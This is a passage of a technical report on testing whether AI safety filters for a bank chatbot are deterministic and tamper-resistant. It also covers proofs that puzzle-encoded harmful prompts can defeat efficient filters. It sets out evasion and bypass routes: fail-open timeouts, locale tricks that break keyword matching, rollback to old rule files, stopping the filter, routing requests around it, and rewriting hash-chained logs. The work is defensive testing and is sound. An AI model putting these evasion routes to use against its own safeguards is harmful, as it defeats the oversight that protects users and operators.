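In the construction, a prompt that looks innocent contains a harmful request that the solution to the puzzle unlocks. The model solves the puzzle and obeys the request, but the filter cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues use this to prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate adversarial prompts from innocent ones. Their usefulness condition requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that blocks everything. The theorem also requires a great many possible innocent prompts, so it doesn't cover a small allowlist of fixed messages.

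The main limitation is that the theorem is about models its authors designed for the purpose. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived. They reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have often foreshadowed real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) gives this reply some support, reporting that the difference in resources between filters and models also matters for unmodified commercial models. But the theorem doesn't show that every model has this weakness, so a bank would have to test its own.

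Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check the model's answers. For every model there is another one, about equally fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem relies on a standard of harm that is very hard to compute. The bank's worry about account balances is different, because a program can easily check whether a reply contains one. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

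They conclude that safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", but their theorems rule out only an external filter that works for every possible model and every possible standard of harm. An external filter might still work for a particular model and a narrow policy.

### What a positive proof guarantees

Some proofs support a filter's claims. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for all inputs, including untested ones. It works best on small programs with exact rules. For example, an engine that enforces a daily spending limit, such as PolicyLayer's $10,000, keeps a running total and approves a charge only if it keeps the total within the limit.

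The proof is by induction. At the start of the day the total is zero, which is within the limit. Suppose the total is within the limit before some request. If the engine approves the charge, the new total is within the limit, because the engine has just checked it. If the engine refuses, the total stays the same. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests in any order. No finite set of tests could establish this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of requests. For larger sets of rules, engineers use a solver, a program that either finds inputs that break the specification or proves that there are none.

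The guarantee depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. If the engine accepts negative amounts, a fake refund would lower the total and make room for further charges. If two charges of $400 arrive at the same moment when the total is $9,600, the engine may compare each with the old total and approve both, bringing the real total to $10,400. The proof also assumes that every charge goes through the engine and that the running code is the verified code. And the specification covers only amounts, so twenty charges of $500 to a fraudster would comply with it.

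Certified robustness is a weaker guarantee that also works for trained classifiers. It is a proof that the verdict on a particular input stays the same under every change of a stated kind and size, such as replacing up to two words in a text.

One way to get such a certificate is to run the classifier only on small parts of the message and take a majority vote of its verdicts. A message of 20 words contains 1,140 different sets of three words. Suppose the classifier judges each set separately, and the filter blocks the message if more than half of the sets, at least 571, get the verdict "block". For a certain forbidden message, 1,026 sets get this verdict. If an attacker replaces any two words, only the 324 sets that contain at least one of those positions can change verdict. At least 702 votes for "block" remain, so the filter is certain to block the new message, whichever two words the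 attacker chose and whatever replaced them. If the attacker replaces three words, 460 sets can change. Only 566 votes for "block" are then guaranteed, fewer than the 571 needed, so the certificate no longer holds.

This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the filter, and it requires no randomness because the filter counts all 1,140 sets. But it covers only replacements, not adding words, reordering them or rewriting the whole sentence, and most of the evasions that worry a bank involve more than two words. The method also requires 1,140 classifier runs per message, and a classifier given only three words at a time will often misjudge the whole message. Nor does the certificate show that a verdict is right. If the filter wrongly passes a forbidden message by the same margin, the same calculation proves that it will still pass that message after any two replacements.

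## Repetition tests of determinism

The obvious way to test whether a filter is deterministic is to send it the same message many times and see whether the verdict changes. The test is easy to run, but identical verdicts are hard to interpret because they cover only the conditions that varied during the test. A filter that gave the same verdict a hundred times on an idle machine may still give a different one when the machine is busy.

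### Levels of determinism

A filter's code can be deterministic even if the service that a customer uses is not. The table lists five levels of the claim, from narrowest to broadest. Every source of change in one row also applies to the rows below it.

| Level | What differs between two runs | How the verdict can change |
|---|---|---|
| The rule or model as a function | Nothing | A language model judge picks its words at random |
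| Repeated runs on one machine | The time of the run | Parallel parts of the program finish in a different order |
| Varying server load | The other requests on the server | The server groups requests differently, or a check times out |
| Different hardware or software | The chip, the driver or a library | A new library does the same calculation in a different order |
| The whole service | Stored history, documents, model version | The vendor replaces the model, or a running total reaches its limit |

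Even fixed rules can fail in the lower rows. Suppose the bank allows 50 milliseconds for each check. At night, the filter blocks a long message in 30 milliseconds. On a busy afternoon, the same check would take 60 milliseconds, so it times out, and if the filter fails open, as Rapidflare's does, the message gets through. Software settings can have the same effect. Many programs convert a message to lower case before they compare it with the rules. On a server with Turkish language settings, some of them turn "PIN" into "pın", with a dotless ı, which no longer matches a rule for "pin". The rule itself is unchanged in both cases, and its author could truthfully call it deterministic.

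Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, say that variation in AI agents can come from the random choice of tokens (words or parts of words), the server's calculations, the context that the program assembles for the model, the code that interprets the answer, and the tools and data the agent uses. Each cause needs its own control. A fixed seed, the number that starts a random number generator, makes the random choices repeatable, but it can't stop a database from changing. Temperature zero usually means only that the model always picks the most probable token instead of choosing at random.

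A judge that also reads the earlier conversation, like Rapidflare's, can pass a sentence in one conversation and block it in another without refuting the claim that it is deterministic, because the earlier conversation is part of its input. The running total is likewise part of the input to PolicyLayer's spending limit.

### Why load can change a model's answer

A model that always picks the most probable token often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it makes no random choices. This happens because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total and alter which token is most probable.

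Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer can store only 1250. Because each addition may lose digits, the order of additions can change the total.

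An extreme case uses 0.1 and 10^20, a one followed by twenty zeros. Standard floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits, and writing out 10^20 + 0.1 exactly takes 22. The computer therefore drops the 0.1, and

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

If it does the subtraction first, nothing gets lost:

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

Thinking Machines Lab also added eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. All were extremely close to zero, but such small differences can affect a program that compares two nearly equal scores.

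Thinking Machines Lab argues that the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models are not usually a source of random variation in a model's answers, although many people blame them for it. A GPU has many cores working in parallel, and its totals would vary at random if the order of addition depended on which core finished first. The operations that produce a language model's answer normally add in a fixed order, as long as the server is handling the same set of requests. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

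The order of addition can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to make better use of the chip. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request in order. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the program may split one request's sum among several cores and then add the subtotals. Suppose the chip rounds every result to three significant digits and has to compute 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4. A single core gets 1004 after the first step and rounds it to 1000. The same happens at each later step, so its total is 1000. If two cores share the work, one gets 1000 + 4, which rounds to 1000, and the other gets 4 + 4 = 8. The subtotals add up to 1008, which rounds to 1010.

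The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would give the same results, but no user knows or controls the whole set. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the changing batch size is the main reason nearly all language model services give varying answers at temperature zero, and services that run on other kinds of chip have the same problem.

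The remedy is batch-invariant code, which gives a request the same result regardless of which other requests the server processes alongside it. It adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, even when another order would be faster. It doesn't guarantee the same result on a different GPU or software version, so a filter that is deterministic under any load can still change its verdicts when the bank moves it to new servers.

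### When a rounding difference matters

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times, alongside varying other prompts, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. They tested four models on four types of GPU. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by 5% or more. Probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 varied much more than those near 0 or 1, and the variation grew with the batch size.

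Their explanation works for filters too. Suppose a filter's model has two options, "block" and "pass", and d is the raw score for "block" minus the raw score for "pass". The probability of "block" is then

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If a message's d is 0, the probability is 50%, and a rounding difference of 0.1 in d raises it to 52.5%. If d is 5, the same difference only raises the probability from 99.33% to 99.39%. The raw scores vary by about the same amount everywhere, but the formula shrinks the effect on probabilities near 0 or 1. With a threshold of 50%, a rounding difference of this size could change the verdict between runs for the message with a d of 0, but not for the one with a d of 5.

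Fu and colleagues found similar amounts of variation on all four types of GPU and in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They measured variation within each type of GPU but did not test whether different types gave the same result. A bank with two types of GPU in its data centres would have to check that separately.

### A thousand identical requests

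Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The server returned 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ in one token, the model continues from different texts, so the answers tend to drift further apart. With batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers were identical.

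The changed code removed the variation completely, which is strong evidence about the cause. The experiment is weaker evidence about filters, because its answers ran to 1,000 tokens and gave the model hundreds of chances to reach a near-tie, whereas a classifier returns one score and some judges return a single word. If the filter's verdict had been the first token, the experiment would have found no variation. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is more likely to vary, because an early change of wording could lead it to a different conclusion.

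Batch-invariant code is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The ordinary server software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 62% longer than the ordinary software.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, by LMSYS, the group behind the open-source server software SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the comparison somewhat overstates SGLang's advantage because the 34.35% covers only two of the three versions of one component that LMSYS tested. The third slowed by about 48%, which brings the average for all three to 39%. The two groups also timed different workloads, so the figures don't show how much of the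 gap comes from better code. Neither group timed a filter, which typically reads a long message and writes very little.

LMSYS also ran a repetition test that a filter's buyer could copy. It sent the same prompt in batches of different sizes, mixed short and long prompts in one batch, and batched prompts that shared opening text. Over 50 trials, the ordinary mode gave three or four different outputs in the simplest test and up to 18 for one of the shared openings. The deterministic mode gave only one distinct output in each case. When LMSYS published these results, the deterministic mode didn't support models spread over more than two GPUs, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A vendor that uses it for a large model would need to show that these limits no longer apply.

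SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed with each request, which makes answers repeatable even at temperatures above zero. A judge that samples its words randomly can therefore still be deterministic if the vendor fixes the seed and counts it as part of the input.

### How often verdicts change

A model can refuse a request in many ways, so different texts can give the same verdict. A filter's user cares mainly about whether the message got through. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, asked how often changing the batch turns a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

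In the first of four studies, Kadadekar sent the same prompts to three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) in batches of different sizes at temperature zero. An automatic scorer found changed verdicts on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge questions. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were genuine. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misread. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%.

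In the second study, which covered 15 models, between zero and 2.39% of safety verdicts changed, depending on the model. Safety verdicts changed about as often as answers to ordinary questions. Of the changed verdicts, 159 went from answering to refusing and 81 from refusing to answering, so varying the batch didn't make these models more permissive overall. The models whose wording changed most often also changed their verdicts most often, which makes unstable wording a useful warning sign of unstable verdicts.

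The third study varied which other prompts shared the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. The model switched between refusing and answering in 31 cases, and in 28 of them it answered a prompt it had refused. That imbalance is worrying, but 31 cases are few, and Kadadekar could confirm that the prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

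The last study is the most informative about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 cases that had changed before and ran them again on one type of GPU. With the standard server software, 22 changed verdict, but with batch-invariant code, neither the verdicts nor the text changed. By the 3/n rule, the true rate among cases like these could still be as high as about 5%. Kadadekar warns that a single reviewer did the hand-checking and that the rerun covered only three small models and one server setup.

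Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, when they repeated their safety tests on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero. Only 12–58% of the responses were byte-for-byte identical, and 1.0–4.3% of the verdicts changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, so the difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 between runs. Someone who compared only the totals would have missed most of the changes. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, and that judge may have caused some of the changed verdicts.

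In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested 876 harmful prompts on four models at four temperatures with five seeds each, and found that 18–28% of prompts got more than one verdict. That range mainly measures the effect of deliberate randomness, so it is not a test of a system claimed to be deterministic. The runs at temperature zero are more relevant, because the seed should make no difference there. In those runs, one model gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and another did so for 17.6%. Across the four models, the verdict changed for about 5–12% of prompts.

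These rates differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Larsen counted a prompt as changed if any of five runs differed, and used three labels (refuse, partial and comply), which allow more disagreement than two. If each run independently had a 2% chance of an unusual label, two runs would disagree about 4% of the time, but a set of five would contain a disagreement about 10% of the time. The studies also used different prompts and models, so averaging their rates into one figure would be a mistake.

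Larsen also measured the judge's inconsistency. One model gave five byte-identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts (5.8%). For another model's identical responses, it did so for one prompt in 643. This check comes closer to testing a filter than any other in these studies, because the judge read a fixed text and returned a verdict, as a filter does. But the judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so much of the inconsistency may come from random sampling, which a vendor could switch off.

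Apart from that check, Kadadekar, Larsen, and Zhang and colleagues measured whether chat models refuse requests. Applying their results to filters is an inference, though it seems reasonable for filters that contain a language model, because these rely on the same kinds of arithmetic, chips and server software. The rates they measured are less likely to apply. A classifier that computes a single score has fewer chances to diverge than a chat model that writes a paragraph, and keyword rules involve none of this arithmetic.

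### Changes that accuracy hides

A vendor can also change a model on purpose to make it cheaper to run. Quantization, for example, stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The usual check is whether the compressed model is about as accurate as the original on a standard test.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found that this check misses most of the changes. They studied reward models, which score answers so that a program can pick the better one, and language models that act as judges. Each model chose between two answers in 2,985 pairs, before and after compression. One reward model scored 88.41% before compression and 88.38% after, but its choice changed in 119 pairs, from right to wrong in 60 and from wrong to right in 59. Across the reward models and four methods of compression, 1.1–12.3% of choices changed.

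Shewale and colleagues use a simple noise model to explain which choices change. Let m be the margin, the original model's score for one answer minus its score for the other. Compression adds an error to the margin, which they treat as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The choice changes if the error is large enough to push the margin past zero, and the probability of that is

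Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

For a filter, the margin would be the distance between a message's score and the blocking threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and σ is 0.3. A message with a score of 2.3 is one σ above the threshold, so the probability that its verdict changes is Φ(−1), or about 16%. The probability falls to about 2% at a score of 2.6, which is two σ above the threshold, and to about 0.1% at 2.9.

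A few borderline messages can therefore account for most of the changes. Suppose that out of 10,000 messages, 400 are one unit from the threshold, 600 are two units away, and the other 9,000 are more than four units away. The model predicts about 64 changes in the first group, 14 in the second and fewer than one in the third, so the first group produces over 80% of the changes with only 4% of the messages.

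In the actual data, at least 89% of the changed choices of every reward model lay within two noise units. The formula predicted too many changes in all 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, and too few for some judges. In the worst case, it predicted 23.6% when the real figure was 37.6%. Counting the changes in a sample worked better than the formula when the later cases were of the same kind. With a sample of 200 problems, the count predicted the rate on the remaining problems to within about one percentage point on average, while the formula was off by 2.35 percentage points.

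The effect of compression also depended on model size. Compression changed 7–12% of the smallest reward model's choices, but only 1–2% of the largest one's. This is probably a problem for vendors, who have good reasons to use small models as filters.

Calling these changes "noise" is slightly misleading, because the original and compressed models may both be deterministic. A message whose verdict changes after compression would then get the new verdict every time, so a repetition test on either version alone would not reveal the change. The tester has to run both versions on the same messages and compare the verdicts one by one.

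### A protocol for repetition tests

Suppose the bank adds a classifier to its keyword rules and the maker calls the whole filter deterministic. The bank should first pin the version, which means recording everything that could affect a verdict and keeping it fixed. This includes the rule file, the classifier's weights and their precision, the server software, the type of GPU, the settings, and any stored state, such as conversation history. The maker may be unable to pin a model hosted by another company, in which case the result may hold only for the day of the test.

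The bank should also ask whether the filter stores its verdicts. A vendor could make almost any filter pass a repetition test by saving the first verdict for each message and returning it whenever the message is repeated. This may be a sensible design, but the first verdict could still depend on the load at the time, and the filter could return a different one after someone clears the store. The tester should switch this feature off or empty the store before each run.

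The next step is to choose the messages. The testable version of "fully deterministic" in the first section used 1,000 different messages with 100 runs each. If the verdict is unstable for 0.16% of messages, as Kadadekar's corrected rate suggests, a random 1,000 would contain fewer than two unstable ones on average, with a 20% chance of containing none. It is more efficient to run a much larger set once, log the scores, and keep the messages closest to the threshold on both sides for the repeated runs. A separate random sample is needed to show how common unstable messages are in ordinary traffic.

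Testers should measure a message's closeness to the threshold in raw scores, because the same gap in probability can be a very different gap in raw score. For example, a message half a percentage point below a 50% threshold is only 0.02 away in raw score, while one half a point below a 99% threshold is about 0.41 away, twenty times as far. If a judge returns a word instead of a score, the tester can run the set a few times and keep the messages for which the judge's wording changes.

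The bank should then resend each message alone, in small and large batches, alongside short and long messages, and at quiet and busy times. It should repeat this on every type of hardware it uses, including the backup servers, which may be older. It should use the server's log to confirm which requests shared a batch, since Kadadekar could not establish this for most cases. Changing one condition at a time makes a changed verdict easier to explain.

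More repeats help only if the conditions vary. A hundred runs of one message at the same batch size may all do exactly the same arithmetic, in which case the bank would learn little more from them than from two runs. Detecting rare outcomes also takes many runs. In the Feynman experiment, eight answers in 1,000 took the less common branch. If the runs were independent, a tester who sent only 100 requests would have had about a 45% chance of missing it.

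The tester should compare the verdict, the score and any text for each message across runs. A score that changes without crossing the threshold is an early warning that the verdict could change too. If a judge gives the same verdict with different reasons, the result is consistent with a claim that verdicts are deterministic, but it disproves a claim that an auditor can reproduce the full record. Comparing only the total number of blocked messages is nearly useless, because one message that becomes blocked can offset another that becomes allowed.

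Finally, someone should check each change by hand. A filter that returns a plain "pass" or "block" avoids the scoring errors that accounted for most of Kadadekar's apparent changes, but the tester can still make mistakes. The second message may have contained a new timestamp, or the filter may have kept the earlier conversation in memory. The input or state would then have been different, so the claim may still be true. If the change is real, the maker can switch to batch-invariant code or narrow the claim to the conditions under which it holds. Sending borderline messages to a human doesn't solve the problem, because it creates two new thresholds, and messages near either one can still be treated differently on different runs.

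If no verdict changes, the bank has good evidence that the filter is deterministic for the messages, versions, loads and hardware it tested. The evidence is stronger if the maker also uses batch-invariant code, which should give the same result at batch sizes that nobody tried. The filter needs another test if the driver changes, the model is compressed or a GPU is added. The test does not show whether the verdicts are right.

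## Tests of tamper-resistance

A repetition test assumes the filter stays the same between runs. Anyone who can edit the rule file, switch the filter off or send requests around it can break that assumption. Tamper tests try to establish who can do these things and who would notice.

### Why "tamper-proof" needs a named attacker

An administrator can always change a filter, so calling one "tamper-proof" means nothing unless the claim specifies an attacker. Smith (2011) writes in *Tamper Evidence* that engineers who build tamper-resistant devices tend to regard the word as "merely an aspiration", though marketing departments may like it. The engineers talk instead about tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence.

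*Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements*, a 2015 specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, compares types of tamper protection to ways of protecting a building. A bank vault is tamper-resistant because it makes theft very hard. An alarm detects an attempt while it is happening. With a tamper-evident system, a later inspection can show that somebody tried. Tamper response is whatever the device does automatically after detecting an attack, such as erasing its keys.

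For the bank's filter, file permissions provide resistance by stopping an employee from editing the rules. A program provides detection by comparing the rule file with an approved copy every minute, and shutting down the chatbot when the two differ is a response. A log provides evidence only if an auditor later checks it.

According to ISO/IEC, physical security is effective only if an attack is unlikely to succeed and likely to be detected, either during the attack or afterwards. The specification also notes that some attackers want only the fame of breaking a product advertised as "secure", so calling a product "tamper-proof" may attract attacks. The US defence definition in NIST's glossary entry *anti-tamper* is less demanding and includes measures that only delay an attacker.

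### How FIPS 140-3 grades the claim

Makers of cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys, have worked with graded security claims since 1994. The current US federal standard is FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Its four security levels are for settings that range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The detailed requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), and cover eleven areas. The table shows three of these areas, based on the security company atsec's summaries of physical protection and logins (2019) and the integrity check (2024).

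| Level | Physical protection | Check that nobody has altered the software | Operator's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Hash, keyed hash or digital signature | None required, but separate roles |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Keyed hash or digital signature | By role or by individual |
| 3 | Strong enclosure that detects and responds to the opening of covers and doors | Digital signature only | By individual |
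| 4 | Complete envelope that detects and responds to tampering, with protection against induced faults | Digital signature only | By individual, with at least two proofs of identity |

Each of the three integrity checks is stricter than the last because it leaves an attacker less to exploit. Anyone can compute a plain hash, so an attacker who can change the program may also be able to replace the stored hash. A keyed hash requires a secret key, but the machine that checks it needs the same key, and an attacker who reads the key there can forge a match. The machine checks a digital signature with only a public key, which can't create signatures, so the maker can keep the private key off the machine.

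A higher level is not always the better purchase. NIST's *Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) recommends Level 1 for modules whose surroundings already provide physical, network and administrative controls. It also limits software-only modules to Level 2 overall. Most safety filters are ordinary software on servers that administrators can change. The draft never took effect and NIST has since retired it, but its limit on software is still a good reason to doubt a filter vendor who claims protection against everybody.

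In the same draft, NIST rates each area separately and uses the lowest rating as the module's overall rating. Under this rule, a filter with excellent code signing and an unprotected log would rightly score badly. Filter makers could also copy the levels. At the first level, customers might be unable to change the filter, and at the second, neither could employees with read-only access. At the third, even an administrator would need a second person's approval to change it.

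FIPS ratings apply only within a stated boundary. A vendor could build a validated encryption module into its filter and truthfully advertise "FIPS-validated cryptography" even if nobody had tested the filter's rules, its settings or the route to the model. Even for the module itself, NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

Approvals under the scheme also expire. All remaining certificates under the previous version move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to *FIPS 140-3*, a page by the security vendor Keyfactor. NIST tells agencies not to use that list for purchasing decisions. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) also covers newly discovered flaws and revoked certificates, whereas few filter vendors say what would make them stop calling their product "tamper-proof".

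### What an attacker can alter, and how to test it

The bank can apply the same approach by listing each part of the filter that someone could alter, with a protection, a test and a pass condition for each.

| Part | Protection | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Signature check at start-up and at fixed intervals | Change one byte, first before a restart and then while the filter is running | The filter refuses to start; when already running, it stops within the stated interval |
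| Rules or weights | Signature and a version number that can only rise | Load an altered file, then an old file with a genuine signature | The filter rejects both |
| Settings | Two people must approve each change | Raise the blocking threshold, or switch the filter to logging without blocking | The change fails without the second approval |
| Update channel | The maker keeps the signing key offline | Offer an update with a wrong signature, then interrupt a genuine update | The old version keeps running and keeps blocking |
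| Logs | Hash chain, with the latest hash held by an outsider | Alter, delete and reorder records, then rewrite the whole chain | The outsider's check reveals every change |
| Route to the model | The model accepts requests only from the filter | Call the model directly from every network and account; stop the filter | No request gets an answer |

The tester should attack the signature check in more than one way. The easy test is to alter a file and restart the filter, but a filter that checks its files only at start-up would miss a change made while it is running. According to atsec, the FIPS 140-3 requirements include a check that the operator can run on demand. The tester should also try replacing the public key. An attacker who can replace it can sign a new rule file with their own private key, and the filter will accept the file.

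A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. The rules in the file may still be bad, and someone who steals the maker's signing key can approve anything. NIST writes that the primary goal in designing a secure system is to "make the cost of any attack greater than the possible payoff". Suppose stealing the maker's key would cost £1 million and one bank's data is worth £200,000. If that bank is the maker's only customer, the theft would lose money. If fifty similar banks use the same filter and accept updates signed with the same key, the payoff is £10 million. Protection that was adequate with one customer may become inadequate as the maker adds more, even if the filter doesn't change.

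**Version rollback** means installing an old version that has a genuine signature. Suppose rule file 40 missed a kind of request and the maker fixed this in file 41. An attacker who kept a copy of file 40 can try to install it without forging a signature. The usual protection is a stored version number that can only go up, so that the filter rejects file 40 after it has run file 41. The tester should offer the old file directly and then restore the whole server from last month's backup, which may also restore the old version number. If file 42 blocks harmless messages, the maker can reissue the rules of file 41 as file 43, so the bank never has to switch off the rollback protection.

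**Stopping the filter** shows whether requests then fail or go straight to the model. The tester should do this in several ways: end the program, delay it beyond its time limit, fill the disk so that it can't write its log, and remove the rule file. Microsoft's toolkit blocks requests when it crashes but lets everything through when it has no policy, so a tester who only crashed it would wrongly conclude that it always blocks. If a filter lets requests through by design when it fails, as Rapidflare's does, that is incompatible with a claim that nobody can disable it. If a filter blocks everything after an error, anyone who can crash it can take the chatbot offline.

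Standards for cryptographic modules treat bypass as a normal thing to test. ISO/IEC defines a "bypass capability" as the ability to partly or wholly circumvent a cryptographic function, and atsec lists a bypass test among the checks that a module must run before it operates. An AI filter could run a similar test at every start-up by sending a known forbidden message along the live route and confirming that a refusal comes back.

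**An insider test** gives the tester a real administrator account. Administrators have to be able to change the filter, so it passes if none of them can make a change alone. One way to enforce this is split knowledge, which NIST defines in the 2009 draft as dividing a key into parts that individually reveal nothing about it. If two employees each hold one part of the signing key, a dishonest administrator needs an accomplice. Individual logins also matter, because a log entry by "admin" doesn't identify who made a change if six people share that account.

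The tester should also try to make a change without anyone noticing. An administrator might disconnect the server from the network, switch off a rule, send a message, restore the rule and reconnect. An outside monitor that only waits for alarms would receive none. If the server has to report every minute, the monitor raises an alarm when reports are missing.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If testers who spend five days on the server can't alter a rule, the result supports a claim about attackers with similar skill, time and access. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the attacks are not random draws from any population. ISO/IEC notes that evaluations may not be comparable when their methods and scope differ or their evaluators vary in competence. The test report should therefore state who the testers were, how long they had and what they tried. NIST's *FIPS 140-3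 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*, which covers cryptographic modules, separates the vendor's evidence from the tester's, and a filter's buyer could ask for the same.

### How a hash-chained log works

An insider who can't avoid leaving a record may try to change it later. A hash-chained log makes this harder by computing each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

H_i = hash(H_{i−1}, record_i)

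Here record_i is the i-th entry in the log, H_i is its hash, and H_0 is a fixed starting value. Because each hash depends on the one before it, the latest hash depends on every record so far.

A toy example uses a log with three records. Each record's code is ten times the message number, plus 1 if the filter blocked the message. Starting from 0, the toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds 17 times the record's code and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the filter wrongly passed message 2, and an insider wants to change the record to say the message was blocked. The insider would have to change its code from 20 to 21.

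| Record | True code | True hash | Code after the change | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (blocked) | 187 | 11 | 187 |
| 2 | 20 (passed) | 137 | 21 (blocked) | 154 |
| 3 | 31 (blocked) | 774 | 31 | 301 |

If the insider changes only the record, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 154, but the log contains 137. If the insider also replaces 137 with 154, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the auditor gets 301 and the log contains 774. The insider has to replace every later hash to make the chain consistent again.

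The insider could easily find another record that produces the old value, because the hash is so short. A real log uses a function such as SHA-256, which produces 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

But an insider who can write to the whole log doesn't need to find one. A computer can recompute a million hashes in seconds, and the rewritten chain will be consistent. In the example, the log will end in 301, and nothing in it will show that it used to end in 774. Only somebody outside the insider's control who kept the number 774 can detect the change. The same applies if the insider deletes the last records, because the shorter chain is also consistent.

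The bank should therefore send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If it sends one every hour, an insider can still rewrite, undetected, any entry made since the last hash was sent. A complete claim of tamper-evidence would include this delay. The hash-chained logs in Microsoft's toolkit have the same limit, so a buyer should ask who outside the firm holds the latest hash.

A hash chain can't reveal events that the filter never recorded, even if an outsider holds the hashes. If a request goes directly to the model, the filter records nothing and the chain remains intact. The chain also can't detect a record that was false from the start, such as when a compromised filter wrote "blocked" after passing a message. Comparing request counts can help reveal missing records. If the model's own server handled 10,000 requests and the filter's log contains 9,990, ten requests got through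 without a record.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea much further. It proposes devices that copy and hash all traffic on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The operator keeps the data, while an outside verifier keeps the hashes. The verifier can later demand any piece of the data for checking in a separate facility, and the operator can't substitute a different version because its hash wouldn't match. Because the hashing happens on the cable, a request from outside would still be hashed even if it bypassed the filter.

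Cankaya and colleagues intended this for verifying international agreements on AI, and it would be excessive for a bank's chatbot. They describe a design and estimate what a demonstration device would cost, but they don't report test results from a working device. The design needs physical monitoring of the building, since a hidden cable would defeat it.

### Checking that the running filter is the one somebody examined

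Suppose the bank's regulator has examined version 2.3 of the filter and wants to know whether the bank is running it. The version number on a screen proves little, because any program can display "2.3". The regulator can combine three kinds of check, each covering a different step between the source code and the filter's verdicts.

#### Reproducible builds

A build process turns source code into the program that runs. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls a build reproducible if anyone who starts with the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. The regulator can then build version 2.3 from the source code it has read and compare the result's hash with that of the maker's program. If the hashes match, nobody has inserted anything during the build. Several free operating systems, including Debian, have invested heavily in this method, mainly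 to protect against a compromised build server.

The method works well for keyword rules and ordinary code but much less well for a trained classifier. Hatta lists what determines a model's weights: the training code, data, training settings, order of random numbers, software tools and hardware. If a developer releases only some of these, outsiders can't check where the weights came from. Researchers have reproduced some deep-learning models exactly, but retraining a large language model just to check it would usually cost too much.

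The regulator can avoid part of this problem by examining the weights file directly and recording its hash, so that it can recognise the same file later. The hash can't show whether somebody put misleading examples into the training data, and nobody can find that out by reading billions of weights.

#### Remote attestation

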